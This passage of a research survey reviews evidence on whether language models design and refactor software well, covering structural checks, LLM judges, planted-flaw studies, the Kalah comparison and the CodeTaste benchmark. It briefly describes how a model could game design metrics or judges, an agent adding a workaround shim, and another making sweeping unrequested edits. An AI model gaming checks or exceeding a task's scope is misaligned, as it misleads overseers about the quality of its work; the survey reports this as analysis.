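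The 64 outcomes that passed every functional test but failed the structural check are better evidence about taste. They are 27% of the 239 outcomes that passed the functional tests, and 13.3% of all outcomes. Three projects produced 48 of the 64, so the 27% figure depends heavily on whether the structural checks for those three are fair.

### Could a good programmer fail?

One of the three is the `add` project, where 17 set-ups wrote a separate function for each numeric type. The structural check looks for a shared definition, such as a template, and allows at most one type-specific function. There is a good argument for this, because a file that the models could read but not change already called `add` with all four types before the first request, so a careful programmer would have anticipated the other types.

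That programmer could still fail the check by writing the addition once, in a private template, and then adding four one-line functions that call it, so that other code can add only these four types. This design keeps the logic in one place and prevents anyone from using `add` to join two pieces of text by accident, but the check would reject it for having too many type-specific functions. Without the 17 failures from this project, the share of outcomes that worked but failed on structure would be 47 of 483, or just under 10%.

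Another project already has code that reads and validates filters, and the request is to accept them in a short form such as `status=open, priority=3`. The good solution converts the short form into the project's existing representation and lets the existing code validate it. The tempting shortcut is to write a second validator. To detect it, the check searches the text of the new code, in part like this:

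```python
has_stoi = "std::stoi" in content
has_isdigit = "std::isdigit" in content
if has_stoi or has_isdigit:
    fail("Suspicious duplicate numeric validation")
```

`std::stoi` and `std::isdigit` are standard C++ functions for converting text to a number and for recognising a digit. A programmer who left a comment saying "`std::stoi` is not needed here" would fail the check, because it searches comments as well as code. But a complete second validator that used a different conversion function, `std::from_chars`, would pass this part of the check. Another part looks for a function called `ParseInlineFilter`, which a programmer could avoid by giving the function another name.

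Zhu and colleagues say these searches are only signals for one particular project. While building each check, they tried it on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses. That makes absurd results less likely, but they could only try the variants they thought of. None of the 23 set-ups solved this task, and we can't tell from that alone how many missed a good design and how many wrote an acceptable one that the check didn't allow for.

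The check for a third project seems fairer because the task was to set up a boundary between two modules, with one passing data to the other, so a programmer had more reason to respect that boundary. In 15 of the 23 outcomes, the program worked, but the function that passed the data also did validation or other work that belonged to the receiving module.

Tailored checks come closer to measuring design quality than formulas or style rules do, because whoever wrote them has already decided what good design is for that program. This also means they don't transfer to other programs. The check for `add` is useless on the reporting program, and someone has to decide what counts as good for each new project.

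### Language models as judges

A language model can read a request, a program and an explanation of the company's plans together, so it might accept an exception that a fixed rule would reject. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method of grading with a model, in which the prompt contains the criteria and the model answers with a number or with yes or no. In one study it describes, Llama 2 judged whether software requirements were good. The model agreed moderately with experts about simple requirements and poorly about complex ones.

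Language models have struggled to judge code even when the question has a definite answer. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested whether eight models could tell if some 2,700 short pieces of Java and Python were correct. GPT-4-turbo did best but was still often wrong. Current models are much stronger and would surely do better. But developers can improve a judge of correctness by comparing its verdicts with test results, while for design they can only compare them with expert opinion.

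*Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that judges come close to human preferences on average, but that their verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the prompt wording. The order of the options also matters, as it did for many of the models that Mokhova and colleagues tested. Asking for each verdict twice, in both orders, and keeping only the consistent ones would have discarded about two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts.

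A judge's agreement with experts is also easy to overestimate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other, separately for cases where people agree and cases where they don't. It also examines whether picking out the disputed cases can make a judge look better than it is.

Suppose, for example, that three reviewers vote on whether to accept a change, and we look only at changes where they split two to one. Only one of the three possible pairs of reviewers agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that flips a coin will match the majority half the time, so it appears to beat the experts.

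There is little evidence on software design itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, suggests that the weaknesses it finds in LLM judges extend to design. It notes that developers work with diagrams and sketches, which a text-only judge receives only as descriptions. It also proposes giving judges some of experts' tacit knowledge. If Polanyi was right about tacit knowledge, a longer list of criteria in the prompt won't convey it, but training a judge on many expert decisions might.

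### Exceptions and targets

A rule can be checked only if it refers to something in the code. Many reasons for an exception lie outside the code, such as whether the company expects a fifth format or whether anybody might pass text to `add`. Someone writing a rule can try to include the exceptions, for example by allowing separate functions when the list of types is fixed. The checker then has to determine whether the list is fixed, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to replace. This is a practical case of Ryle's regress of rules. Refactorings that people have made are a better source of rules, but the reasons for them may also lie outside the code.

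Another problem is that a score stops being a good measure once people aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Gemini 3.1 Pro's one-class games had perfect cohesion although nobody had rewarded the model for cohesion. If a developer did reward it, training would favour whatever raised the score most easily, and keeping everything in one method is easier than finding a good division into classes.

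The other scores are also easy to game. Average complexity per class penalises the one-method program, which scores 6, but adding eight empty classes lowers the average to 0.67. A model could learn to get past the filter check's searches, described above, by avoiding three function names. It could satisfy a judge with a confident comment about why the design is flexible. Hiding the checks, as Zhu and colleagues do, protects a benchmark better than it would protect a training reward, because a model trained over many attempts can learn what a hidden check penalises.

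Using several scores together makes cheating harder, since the empty classes that improve an average also increase the number of classes. Functional tests can also be cheated to some degree, because a program can pass them by handling only the tested inputs. But passing still requires the right output for those inputs, which is part of what the user wanted, whereas nobody wants a lack-of-cohesion score of 0 for its own sake.

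Both problems are milder when the aim is to catch bad code, where experts also seem to agree most. A tool that flags any method with 50 branches will rarely be wrong, and a model that splits up such a method to pass the check has probably improved it a little. Choosing between the seven parts and a plain function call is harder to automate, because the right choice can change with the company's plans even when the code stays the same.

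## Whether models apply the principles they can state

A programmer who can define coupling may still overlook it in a large program. Saad and colleagues tested language models for the same weakness by planting design flaws in real Java code and asking the models about them with less and less help.

### Planted flaws

The code came from 210 open-source projects. To create coupling, Saad and colleagues made classes get the objects they depended on for themselves, in one of three ways. In the reporting program, the least obvious one would look like this:

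```java
class Report {
    private final Destination destination;

    Report(Destination destination) {
        this.destination = Email.create();
    }
}
```

The constructor accepts any destination but ignores it, so this class can only send emails. Saad and colleagues then surrounded the coupled classes with unrelated ones, which made up 10% to 90% of the code the model saw.

To damage cohesion, they took classes whose methods belonged together and copied in methods and variables from up to nine unrelated classes. They gave each resulting class a random name so that the name contained no clues.

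The questions came with three levels of help:

| Help | Coupling | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Are these two classes tightly coupled? | Do these two methods belong together? |
| Complete | Which classes is this one tightly coupled to? | Which other methods belong with this one? |
| Discover | Find every tightly coupled pair | Sort all the methods by responsibility |

Even in the last row, the model is told what to look for, so the study tests whether a model can recognise a breach of a principle, not whether it follows the principle when nobody has mentioned it.

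All five models were small. Three were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Saad and colleagues chose partly because they were cheap to run. Much stronger models were already available, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

### What the scores measure

For coupling, the score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the pairs a model flagged that really are coupled) with recall $R$ (the share of the coupled pairs that it flagged):

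$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Averaged over all noise levels, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.918 when confirming, 0.605 when completing and 0.230 when discovering. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.910, 0.783 and 0.421 on the same tasks. The largest DeepSeek model's score fell less. At the lowest noise level, it dropped from 0.90 when confirming to 0.61 when discovering, while GPT-5 Nano's dropped from 0.97 to 0.32.

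With the least noise, a model could score highly for confirming without recognising coupling at all. About 90% of the pairs were coupled, so always answering "yes" would give a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95, which is higher than the largest DeepSeek model's score. With the most noise, only about 10% of the pairs were coupled, and always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.18. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.79 there and Gemini 0.77, which is much better evidence that they can recognise coupling.

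Discovering is harder partly because there are so many pairs to search. Among $n$ classes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 classes make 190. The DeepSeek models' reasoning traces show that they often stopped early. With the most noise, the largest model mentioned only about 61% of the classes before answering. Saad and colleagues read 20 of these traces and found that the models recognised that they needed to go through the classes one at a time. The problem therefore looks more like an incomplete search than ignorance of what coupling is.

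Sorting methods by responsibility needs a different score, the adjusted Rand index. It counts pairs of methods. Suppose $a$ pairs are together in both the correct grouping and the model's, $b$ are together in the correct one, $c$ are together in the model's, and there are $n$ pairs in all. By chance, one would expect $e = bc/n$ pairs to be together in both. The index is

$$\frac{a - e}{\frac{1}{2}(b + c) - e},$$

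which is 1 for a perfect answer and about 0 for a random one. The class `EmailedReport` from the discussion of cohesion formulas has four methods that do two jobs. `load` and `render` belong together, and so do `set_address` and `send`. If a model puts the first three in one group and leaves `send` alone, then $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = 3$ and $n = 6$, so the index is 0, even though the model correctly kept `load` with `render`.

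On this scale, Gemini averaged 0.466, GPT-5 Nano 0.434 and the largest DeepSeek model 0.365. When the models only had to confirm that two methods belonged together, extra noise made little difference. The largest DeepSeek model scored 0.825 with methods from one foreign class and 0.827 with methods from nine. This makes sense because one can often tell whether two methods use the same variables without looking at the rest of the class.

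### Developers on the same tasks

Saad and colleagues also gave a sample of the tasks to seven people: four academics, two developers from industry and a graduate student. These are their average scores on the noisiest tasks, next to those of whichever model did best:

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling, confirm | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Coupling, complete | 0.823 | 0.733 |
| Coupling, discover | 0.483 | 0.377 |
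| Cohesion, confirm | 0.949 | 0.801 |
| Cohesion, discover | 0.704 | 0.419 |

Each number is based on at most seven tasks, so small differences are not meaningful. Saad and colleagues conclude that the models are like interns, who do well at clearly defined jobs but struggle when they have to find the problem themselves.

People's coupling score fell too, by half between confirming and discovering, so the fall in the models' scores doesn't by itself show that their knowledge is unusually shallow. The best model reached 78% of the human score on the hardest coupling task but only 60% on the hardest cohesion task. Sorting methods by responsibility is close to deciding which classes a program should have, so I would give the cohesion gap more weight if the sample were larger.

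### One board game, many programs

In their comparison of students and models, Zhang and colleagues went further by having the models write a whole program. The assignment was Kalah, a game for two. Each player's pits are six houses, which hold seeds, and a store for the seeds they win. The program had to pass 19 tests, each a complete game.

The human side consisted of 93 student projects from 2021, before coding assistants were widely available, and 57 from 2024. The students were postgraduates on a course about maintainability. On the other side, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote the game 90 times under each of three levels of guidance:

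| Guidance | What the prompt said about design |
|---|---|
| None | Follow Java's conventions for names and layout |
| Broad | The same, plus one line asking for a clear object-oriented design |
| Specific | The same conventions, plus advice to base classes on the concepts in the requirements, give each class one responsibility, keep methods short and limit coupling |

A model could try up to five times to repair a program that failed a test. Zhang and colleagues kept only the programs that eventually passed everything, which was 795 of the 810. Here are the medians, in the order none, broad, specific:

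| Model | Classes | Code smells per 1,000 lines | Share of code in the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4, 6, 6 | 71, 20, 16 | 52%, 43%, 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4, 5, 5 | 54, 51, 48 | 50%, 42%, 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1, 2, 4 | 425, 320, 207 | 100%, 65%, 52% |

For GPT-5.4, adding a single line about object-oriented design significantly changed 12 of the 13 structural measures, while replacing that line with the longer advice significantly changed only two. Both changes strongly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose median program without guidance consisted of a single class. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code smells hardly changed.

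Even with the fullest guidance, the models divided the game up differently from the students. Zhang and colleagues picked out six concepts in the requirements and checked how many programs had a class for each:

| Concept | Students, 2021 | Students, 2024 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 82% | 81% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Game | 68% | 63% | 99% | 96% | 33% |
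| Player | 86% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| Pit | 63% | 32% | 1% | 24% | 12% |
| House | 78% | 63% | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Store | 70% | 51% | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Median number of concepts | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The models had little trouble with the classes they created. Every model-written program with a `House` class made exactly 12 houses per game, as the rules require, compared with 84% of the 2021 student projects that had one. The models went wrong in the other programs by not giving houses their own class.

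The 2024 students fall between the earlier students and the models on many measures. AI assistance is an obvious explanation, but nobody recorded which students used it, and the two classes may have differed in other ways.

### No inheritance because nothing is left to inherit

The models' programs also had shallower inheritance than the students'. The median program had no subclasses, for every model and at every level of guidance. By this measure alone, the programs appear to follow the principle "favour composition over inheritance" very well.

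A more likely explanation is in the table of concepts. Programs with classes for pits, houses and stores typically make the last two subclasses of the first:

```java
abstract class Pit { int seeds; }
class House extends Pit { }
class Store extends Pit { }
```

A program can also keep the whole board in a list of 14 numbers:

```java
int[] seeds = new int[14];
```

The second version doesn't use inheritance because it has no houses or stores that could inherit anything. It doesn't use composition either, since no object delegates part of its work to another.

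Inheritance depth doesn't distinguish these cases. In the reporting program, too, the version with seven parts and the version with one long `run` method both had a depth of 0. But composition produces several small classes that hold and call one another, which raises total coupling. The models' Kalah programs generally had fewer classes and less total coupling than the students', with more of the code in the largest class. Zhang and colleagues call this oversimplification.

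A low number of code smells can be misleading in the same way. Some smells concern how work is divided among classes, so they have little chance to appear in a program with hardly any classes. With broad guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median program had two classes and no class-level smells, but many smaller problems in its methods. Overall, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer smells than the students, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more.

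Older models did worse on this measure. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) tested four models released between 2021 and 2023, including Codex and GPT-3.5, on 1,000 short Java tasks. The models' solutions had 63% more smells on average than the human reference solutions, and about 30% more on tasks about inheritance. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Paul and colleagues counted smells per solution, which penalises long programs, while Zhang and colleagues counted them per thousand lines.

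The list of 14 numbers is defensible because the assignment described the whole game, a house does little except hold seeds, and a short program is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues also identified the concepts mainly by class names. GPT-5.4's median program had six classes but only three of the listed concepts, so its other classes divided the program in some other way, which a reviewer might have liked just as well.

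That defence is weaker for the programs written with the fullest guidance. The prompt included an instruction to base classes on the concepts in the requirements, which include houses and stores. GPT-5.4 didn't write a `House` class in any of its 90 attempts.

### Inheritance in models' designs

There appears to be no published test of whether current models choose between composition and inheritance according to which better suits the program. The closest evidence comes from studies of class diagrams, which show a program's classes and the links between them, and most of it concerns older models.

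One example is almost exactly the mistake the maxim warns about. He, Chen and Cao (2026), in *From What to How*, gave models a finished design and asked for the code. The design was for a system that handles papers submitted to a conference, and each user held a list of roles. In simplified form:

```java
class User { List<UserRole> roles; }

class Author extends UserRole { }
class Reviewer extends UserRole { }
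```

The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed it to this:

```java
class Author extends User { }
class Reviewer extends User { }
```

In the model's version, a user is either an author or a reviewer, so someone who submits a paper and also reviews other people's would need two accounts. The prompt already contained the better design, in which the roles were separate objects. The model only had to see why they were separate or copy them faithfully. This is a single case from a model released in January 2025.

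He and colleagues also asked seven models to draw class diagrams for 30 small systems, and compared the results with their own reference designs. The references contain 43 inheritance links. The full DeepSeek-R1 found 91% of them, but only 76% of the inheritance links it drew were in the references. It therefore drew about 51 links, eight more than the references contain, and about 39 of them were correct.

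The same calculation for the other models shows that all seven drew too many inheritance links, by between 7% and 40%. Six of the seven also drew too few links in which one object holds or refers to another. GPT-4o Mini, for example, drew about 98 of these where the references have 137. This is weak evidence that models up to early 2025 leaned towards inheritance, because most links between objects aren't alternatives to inheritance. A library has to refer to its books whether or not the design uses subclasses.

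Liang, Liang and Wang (2026), in *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*, found errors in both directions. They compared diagrams by three models with diagrams by experts for three systems, and counted the classes that took part in inheritance, either as a superclass or as a subclass:

| System | Experts | GPT-4 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 18 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
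| Online cinema | 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Question-and-answer site | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

GPT-4 used no inheritance in two of the three systems. In the third, it used more than twice as much as the experts and built a hierarchy with an extra level. Each model drew each diagram only once, so another attempt might have given a different result.

Missing classes explain some of the zeros, as they probably do in Kalah. GPT-4 left out 13 of the car park's 25 main classes. But DeepSeek-R1 found all 13 main classes of the online cinema and still used far less inheritance than the experts, so it must have either failed to identify what the classes had in common or not used it.

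Liang and colleagues take the experts' shallow hierarchies as a sign that they preferred composition. Their own data make that doubtful, because 14 of the experts' classes in the car park were subclasses of another four. That is a lot of inheritance, even if none of it goes deeper than one level.

*Design Patterns* describes a standard way to use composition, called Strategy, in which one object holds another that does part of its job, such as a `Report` that holds a format. *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026) found that when Claude used this pattern, it often left out the link between the two objects, as if it had designed the formats but never given the report one. Gemini sometimes produced inheritance hierarchies that contradicted each other. These models had apparently learned what the pattern's parts were more reliably than how they fit together.

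In everyday programming, the differences between people and models are very small. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared the code they referred to with older, human-written code from the same projects. In C++, the human-written classes were slightly deeper in their inheritance hierarchies, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In Python, the AI-written classes were deeper, by an even smaller margin, and in Java there was no significant difference.

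This is weak evidence about models' own preferences. Mao and colleagues point out that programmers had chosen which suggestions to keep and may have edited them. A class added to an existing project may also have to inherit from classes the project already uses, in which case its inheritance depth reflects an earlier design decision.

### Ignorance, habit or good sense

The results don't fit well with the idea that models design badly because they don't know the principles. Even GPT-5 Nano could usually confirm that two classes were coupled when nine tenths of the code was irrelevant, and GPT-5.4 reorganised its programs after one general sentence of instruction. The DeepSeek model that turned roles into kinds of user seems to have lacked some understanding, but it is much weaker than current models.

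The Kalah results fit better with the idea that models have knowledge they don't use until asked. The change in GPT-5.4 is the clearest sign of this. Needle in the Repo also suggests it, because its requests never mention design and over a quarter of the outcomes that worked had the wrong structure.

However, "object-oriented" is a strong hint. A model could respond to it by writing more classes without judging whether the program needs them, and most of the Kalah measures would move in the same direction whether or not it made that judgement. If the prompt had only led the models to use good judgement they already had, the fullest guidance should also have brought their choice of classes closer to the students' than it did.

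Finally, the models may have been right to keep things simple. Nothing in the prompt without guidance suggested that anybody would change the game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's median answer to that prompt was only 108 lines long. The case for separate formats and destinations in the reporting program also depends on the company wanting more of them.

Small tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild entire existing programs, and they still tended to put most of the code in a few files. Across 207 attempts by nine models, the median attempt had 3 files and 1,173 lines, while the median original had 15 files and 3,068 lines. The models also wrote fewer and longer functions. Some of the difference may come from the programming language, which the models were free to change, and one file can hold several classes. But a program of over a thousand lines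 is large enough for its structure to matter.

To distinguish good sense from habit, researchers could ask a model for the reporting program twice, once adding that the company expects new formats every year and once adding that it will only ever print PDFs. Neither request would mention design. A model that keeps programs simple for good reasons should separate the formats from the destinations only in the first case. A model that writes the same program both times is following a habit, whichever program it writes.

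## Whether models see for themselves what needs restructuring

Replacing the 12 report subclasses with seven parts requires noticing that formats and destinations vary separately, then changing every file that uses the old classes without breaking the program. A team can choose the redesign and leave the editing to an agent. CodeTaste, a benchmark by Thillen and colleagues, measures how much worse agents do when they also have to choose the redesign.

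### One hundred real refactorings

CodeTaste consists of 100 refactorings that developers carried out in 87 open-source repositories, in six programming languages. The average refactoring changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines. Thillen and colleagues searched GitHub for changes that touched at least 45 files and had words such as "deduplicate" in their descriptions, then used a language model to rank the candidates.

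An agent starts from the repository as it stood before the developers' change. When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs the project's own tests to check that the program still works. It also applies about 81 static rules, which are search patterns for code structure. On average, 63 describe code that should vanish and 18 describe code that should appear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from a description of the refactoring. A program then kept only the "vanish" rules that matched the old code but not the developers' new code, and the "appear" rules that matched the new code but not the old.

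One pair of rules concerns a chart in a web application, which needs to know the current colour theme. The old code got it through a general function that could read any of the application's stored data:

```javascript
const { theme } = useStoreSelector((state) => state.settings)
```

The developers moved to separate functions for separate kinds of data, so an acceptable new version is:

```javascript
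const theme = useSettingStore((state) => state.theme)
```

In simplified form, the two rules are:

```
must vanish:  useStoreSelector($SELECTOR)
must appear:  $HOOK($STATE => $STATE.$FIELD)
              where $HOOK is a name of the form use...Store
```

The words with dollar signs stand for any code. An agent that named its function `useSystemStore` would satisfy both rules, so they don't require an exact copy of the developers' work. But an agent that passed the theme to every component as an argument would remove the old calls without adding the new ones, so it would lose a point for a design that a reviewer might accept.

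If an agent satisfies $s$ of the $R$ rules for a task, its alignment score is

$$A = P \times \frac{s}{R},$$

where $P$ is 1 if the tests show no regression and 0 otherwise. Satisfying 60 of 81 rules therefore earns 74% if the program still works and nothing if it doesn't.

### Told what to do, or only where to look

Each refactoring comes with two versions of the request. The detailed one averages about 1,900 characters and specifies the redesign. The open one averages 38 characters and names only an area to improve, as in "Improve internal organization and naming". Agents tried the open version in three ways, two of which involved planning first. These are the average alignment scores:

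| Model | Detailed request | Open request | Open, with a plan | Open, with the best of several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

When given detailed requests, the agents lost many points by breaking code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules but passed the tests on only 43% of the tasks. Thillen and colleagues noticed that it often ran search-and-replace commands across a whole repository. GPT-5.2 made more targeted edits and passed the tests on 76% of the tasks.

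On open requests, GPT-5.2 passed the tests on 87% of tasks but satisfied only 10.6% of the rules, so broken code doesn't explain the low scores. Most of its changes worked but weren't the ones the developers had made. GPT-5.2's changes were also much smaller, averaging 632 lines against the developers' 1,954, excluding comments, documentation and configuration.

GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-5.1 Codex Mini at carrying out a redesign, but only slightly better at choosing one. It scored twice as high when both models had instructions, and less than one point higher when neither did.

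### What a plan adds

When an agent plans first, it writes a proposal and then starts over with that proposal as its instructions. Planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score and more than doubled the size of its changes, but the average gain across all five agents was 2.2 points, and MiniMax M2.7 did worse.

For the last column of the table, each agent wrote several plans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw the full description of the developers' refactoring, picked the plan closest to it. This method wouldn't work in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it helps distinguish agents that thought of the developers' redesign and preferred something else from agents that never thought of it. If GPT-5.2 had usually included the developers' redesign among its plans, its score should have been much closer to the 69.6% it achieved with instructions. It scored 20.6%, so it seems that GPT-5.2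 mostly didn't think of that redesign.

The judge's mistakes account for some of the shortfall. Where Thillen and colleagues could check, the judge picked the better of two plans about 71% of the time. With only 100 tasks, chance could also move each of GPT-5.2's three scores on open requests by four to six points.

### Whether a low score means poor taste

For the database tool Bytebase, the open request was "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardised the names of certain constants in 51 files of the web interface. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the routing code on the server, and GPT-5.2 removed an old method from the interface. Both scored zero. An experienced programmer given the same three words would probably have scored zero too, since nothing in them suggests renaming constants.

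Other failures are harder to excuse. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were asked to improve the "internal organization and naming" of Mockito, a Java testing library. Its developers had divided one crowded package into five, but the models, working without a plan, mainly corrected misspelt class names and tidied a few others. GPT-5.2 was also asked to update an outdated testing dependency that 178 test files imported in the AWS command-line tool. It left all those files alone and added a small module that redirected the old import to the new library. Many reviewers would call that a workaround regardless of what the developers had done.

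On the same task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the 178 files but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules. It lost points for importing the new library directly, whereas the developers had imported it through their own helper file. Thillen and colleagues concede that this penalty is "a bit harsh".

The agents did best where there was little to decide. In gqlgen, a Go project, they were asked to modernise type declarations, which the developers had done by replacing `interface{}` everywhere with `any`, a newer name for the same type. GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule without a plan. Each of the 100 tasks can add up to one percentage point to the average, so this one may account for about an eighth of GPT-5.2's 7.9%.

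The benchmark can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to poor judgement, because nobody has tested people on the open requests. Thillen and colleagues say they can't predict how closely another programmer would match the original developers. Experienced programmers often disagree about which of two acceptable designs is better, so even a very good programmer would fall well short of 100%.

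Some rules are also arbitrary. Thillen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro remove "appear" rules that enforced a choice another developer might reasonably not have made, such as a particular class name. A human expert checked 30 of its decisions and agreed with 24. Of the 19 rules that Gemini kept, the expert considered five arbitrary. This is a limited problem because "vanish" rules are far more numerous, and an agent can often satisfy them with its own design. On open requests, GPT-5.2 satisfied only 10.3% of the "vanish" rules, mostly leaving in place the code that the developers had wanted to remove.

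Thillen and colleagues argue that ordinary training already captures some human preferences. Their argument depends on stronger models scoring higher, and the evidence for that is thin for open requests without a plan. The only statistically significant difference in alignment is between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, and it disappears when only the rules are counted and not the tests, so it may reflect how often Qwen3 breaks programs. The evidence is stronger for the best of several plans, where GPT-5.2 satisfied significantly more rules than each of the other four models.

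All five models are now old. In November 2026, Thillen and colleagues still listed no others on the benchmark's public leaderboard, so it is unknown whether current models choose better.

### Newer models, with the redesign described

Newer models have become better at carrying out a redesign. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes 70 refactoring tasks in which the agent is told roughly what to extract, split or move. It succeeds if it passes the tests and Claude Opus 4.5 judges that it meets every essential criterion on a list written by experts. On a sample of 30 tasks, the success rate rose over eight months from under 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 45% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5 reached 55% on the full set by June 2026, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

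The agents' most common failure was to leave the job unfinished. They would move logic into a shared module without deleting the original, which creates the kind of duplication the refactoring was supposed to remove. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) specifies its 170 refactorings precisely, and the best model tested completed 41.2% of them. Even when told what to restructure, then, agents can't yet reliably complete a large redesign.

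In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had Qwen3 Coder 30B, the weakest model in CodeTaste, refactor 24,620 single-file solutions to programming contests under two conditions. In one, the model looked for problems itself. In the other, it could call CodeScene, the commercial code checker, which listed the code smells in the file and where they were, but the model still had to decide what to change. The model wasn't shown the tests in either condition.

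Without the list of code smells, Qwen3 mostly made cosmetic edits. With the list, it made more structural ones, such as splitting up long methods, and its rate of effective refactorings rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. This suggests that Qwen3 could make structural changes that it didn't identify as necessary on its own. But a refactoring counted as effective if the tests passed and CodeScene's own score rose, so the list steered the model towards the measure used to grade it. One of the researchers also works for CodeScene.

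But on the worst files, the list lowered the success rate, because the model attempted bigger changes and broke more programs. It also led the model to introduce new coupling smells. Contest solutions that fit in one file can't show whether a model would notice a bad division of work between files, which is what most of CodeTaste is about.

### What agents refactor in real projects

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do outside benchmarks. They collected 3,907 commits (recorded sets of changes) in which agents refactored Java code and said so, and used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the purpose of each. Reducing duplication was the purpose of 1.1% of the agents' commits, compared with 13.7% for people. Making code reusable was the purpose of 4.6%, compared with 12.9% for people.

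The comparison is shaky because the human figures come from a 2014 study at Microsoft, with different programmers, projects and methods. More than half of the agents' commits were classified as "maintainability", which Horikawa and colleagues found to be a catch-all, and some of those commits may have removed duplicated code. Horikawa and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the agent or the developer had started each refactoring. If developers mostly give agents routine cleaning, the 1.1% reflects how people use agents rather than what agents notice.

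Pearson's *Here's where AI coding agents are delivering reliable code refactoring* used an earlier version of the study to argue that companies should keep architectural work for people. In that version, 35.8% of the agents' refactorings were "low-level" changes inside methods, compared with 24.4% of people's. In the revised version, the agents' share is 27.6%, which removes most of the gap. The levels are a weak measure of design anyway, because renaming a method counts as "high-level". The number of code smells is more informative, and a typical refactoring by an agent didn't change it.

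Python projects show a similar pattern. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) used a trained classifier to look for improvements in 747 commits by agents. It found better modularity in 9.5% and better maintainability in 14.9%. They read 100 of the commits without a detected improvement, and many were small mechanical edits such as renaming. Projects still merged 73.5% of the pull requests. The study did not compare the agents' commits with human ones, and the projects' developers may have wanted only modest cleaning.

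*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 128 bug reports and feature requests from Java projects to study what agents restructure when nobody asks them to. About 37% of the human solutions included some refactoring, compared with 21% of the patches by agents running models from 2024 and 2025. People tended to move part of a method into a method of its own, while agents more often just gave a name to part of an expression.

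Sometimes it is better to leave the structure alone. In another of their examples, an agent asked to delete three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of structural changes in 89 files. The lower rate for agents is therefore not a fault in itself, but it does suggest that these agents seldom improved the surrounding structure while fixing a bug, as people often do when they refactor.

### Edits that no test needs

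Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. They took patches that had passed a task's tests, undid one block of changed lines at a time, and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but most of the surplus was tests and documentation. By one check, 89% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were necessary, compared with 86% in the developers' patches. Developers scored higher on a stricter check, but it used their patches as the reference and so favoured them. On longer tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, agents and developers were about equal, and the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code.

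So current agents don't pad their code much more than people do. That doesn't mean they organise it well, and this method can't reward good organisation. If a programmer fixing a bug also rewrote the clumsy invoice loop nearby, undoing the rewrite would leave every test passing, so the method would count the improvement as unneeded. But few of the agents' surplus blocks were improvements of that sort. When Goel and colleagues tested the blocks with more inputs, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error in a situation the original tests didn't cover. Most of the rest were redundant checks.

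They also asked models to justify every block of their own patches and drop whatever they couldn't defend. According to the stricter check, about two thirds of the blocks the models dropped were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all unneeded blocks. An automatic procedure that removed code whenever the available tests still passed found 67%, but it also deleted more code that the program needed. When asked, the models could evidently recognise some of the unneeded code in their own patches, but they defended most of it.

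## Whether design holds up as a program grows

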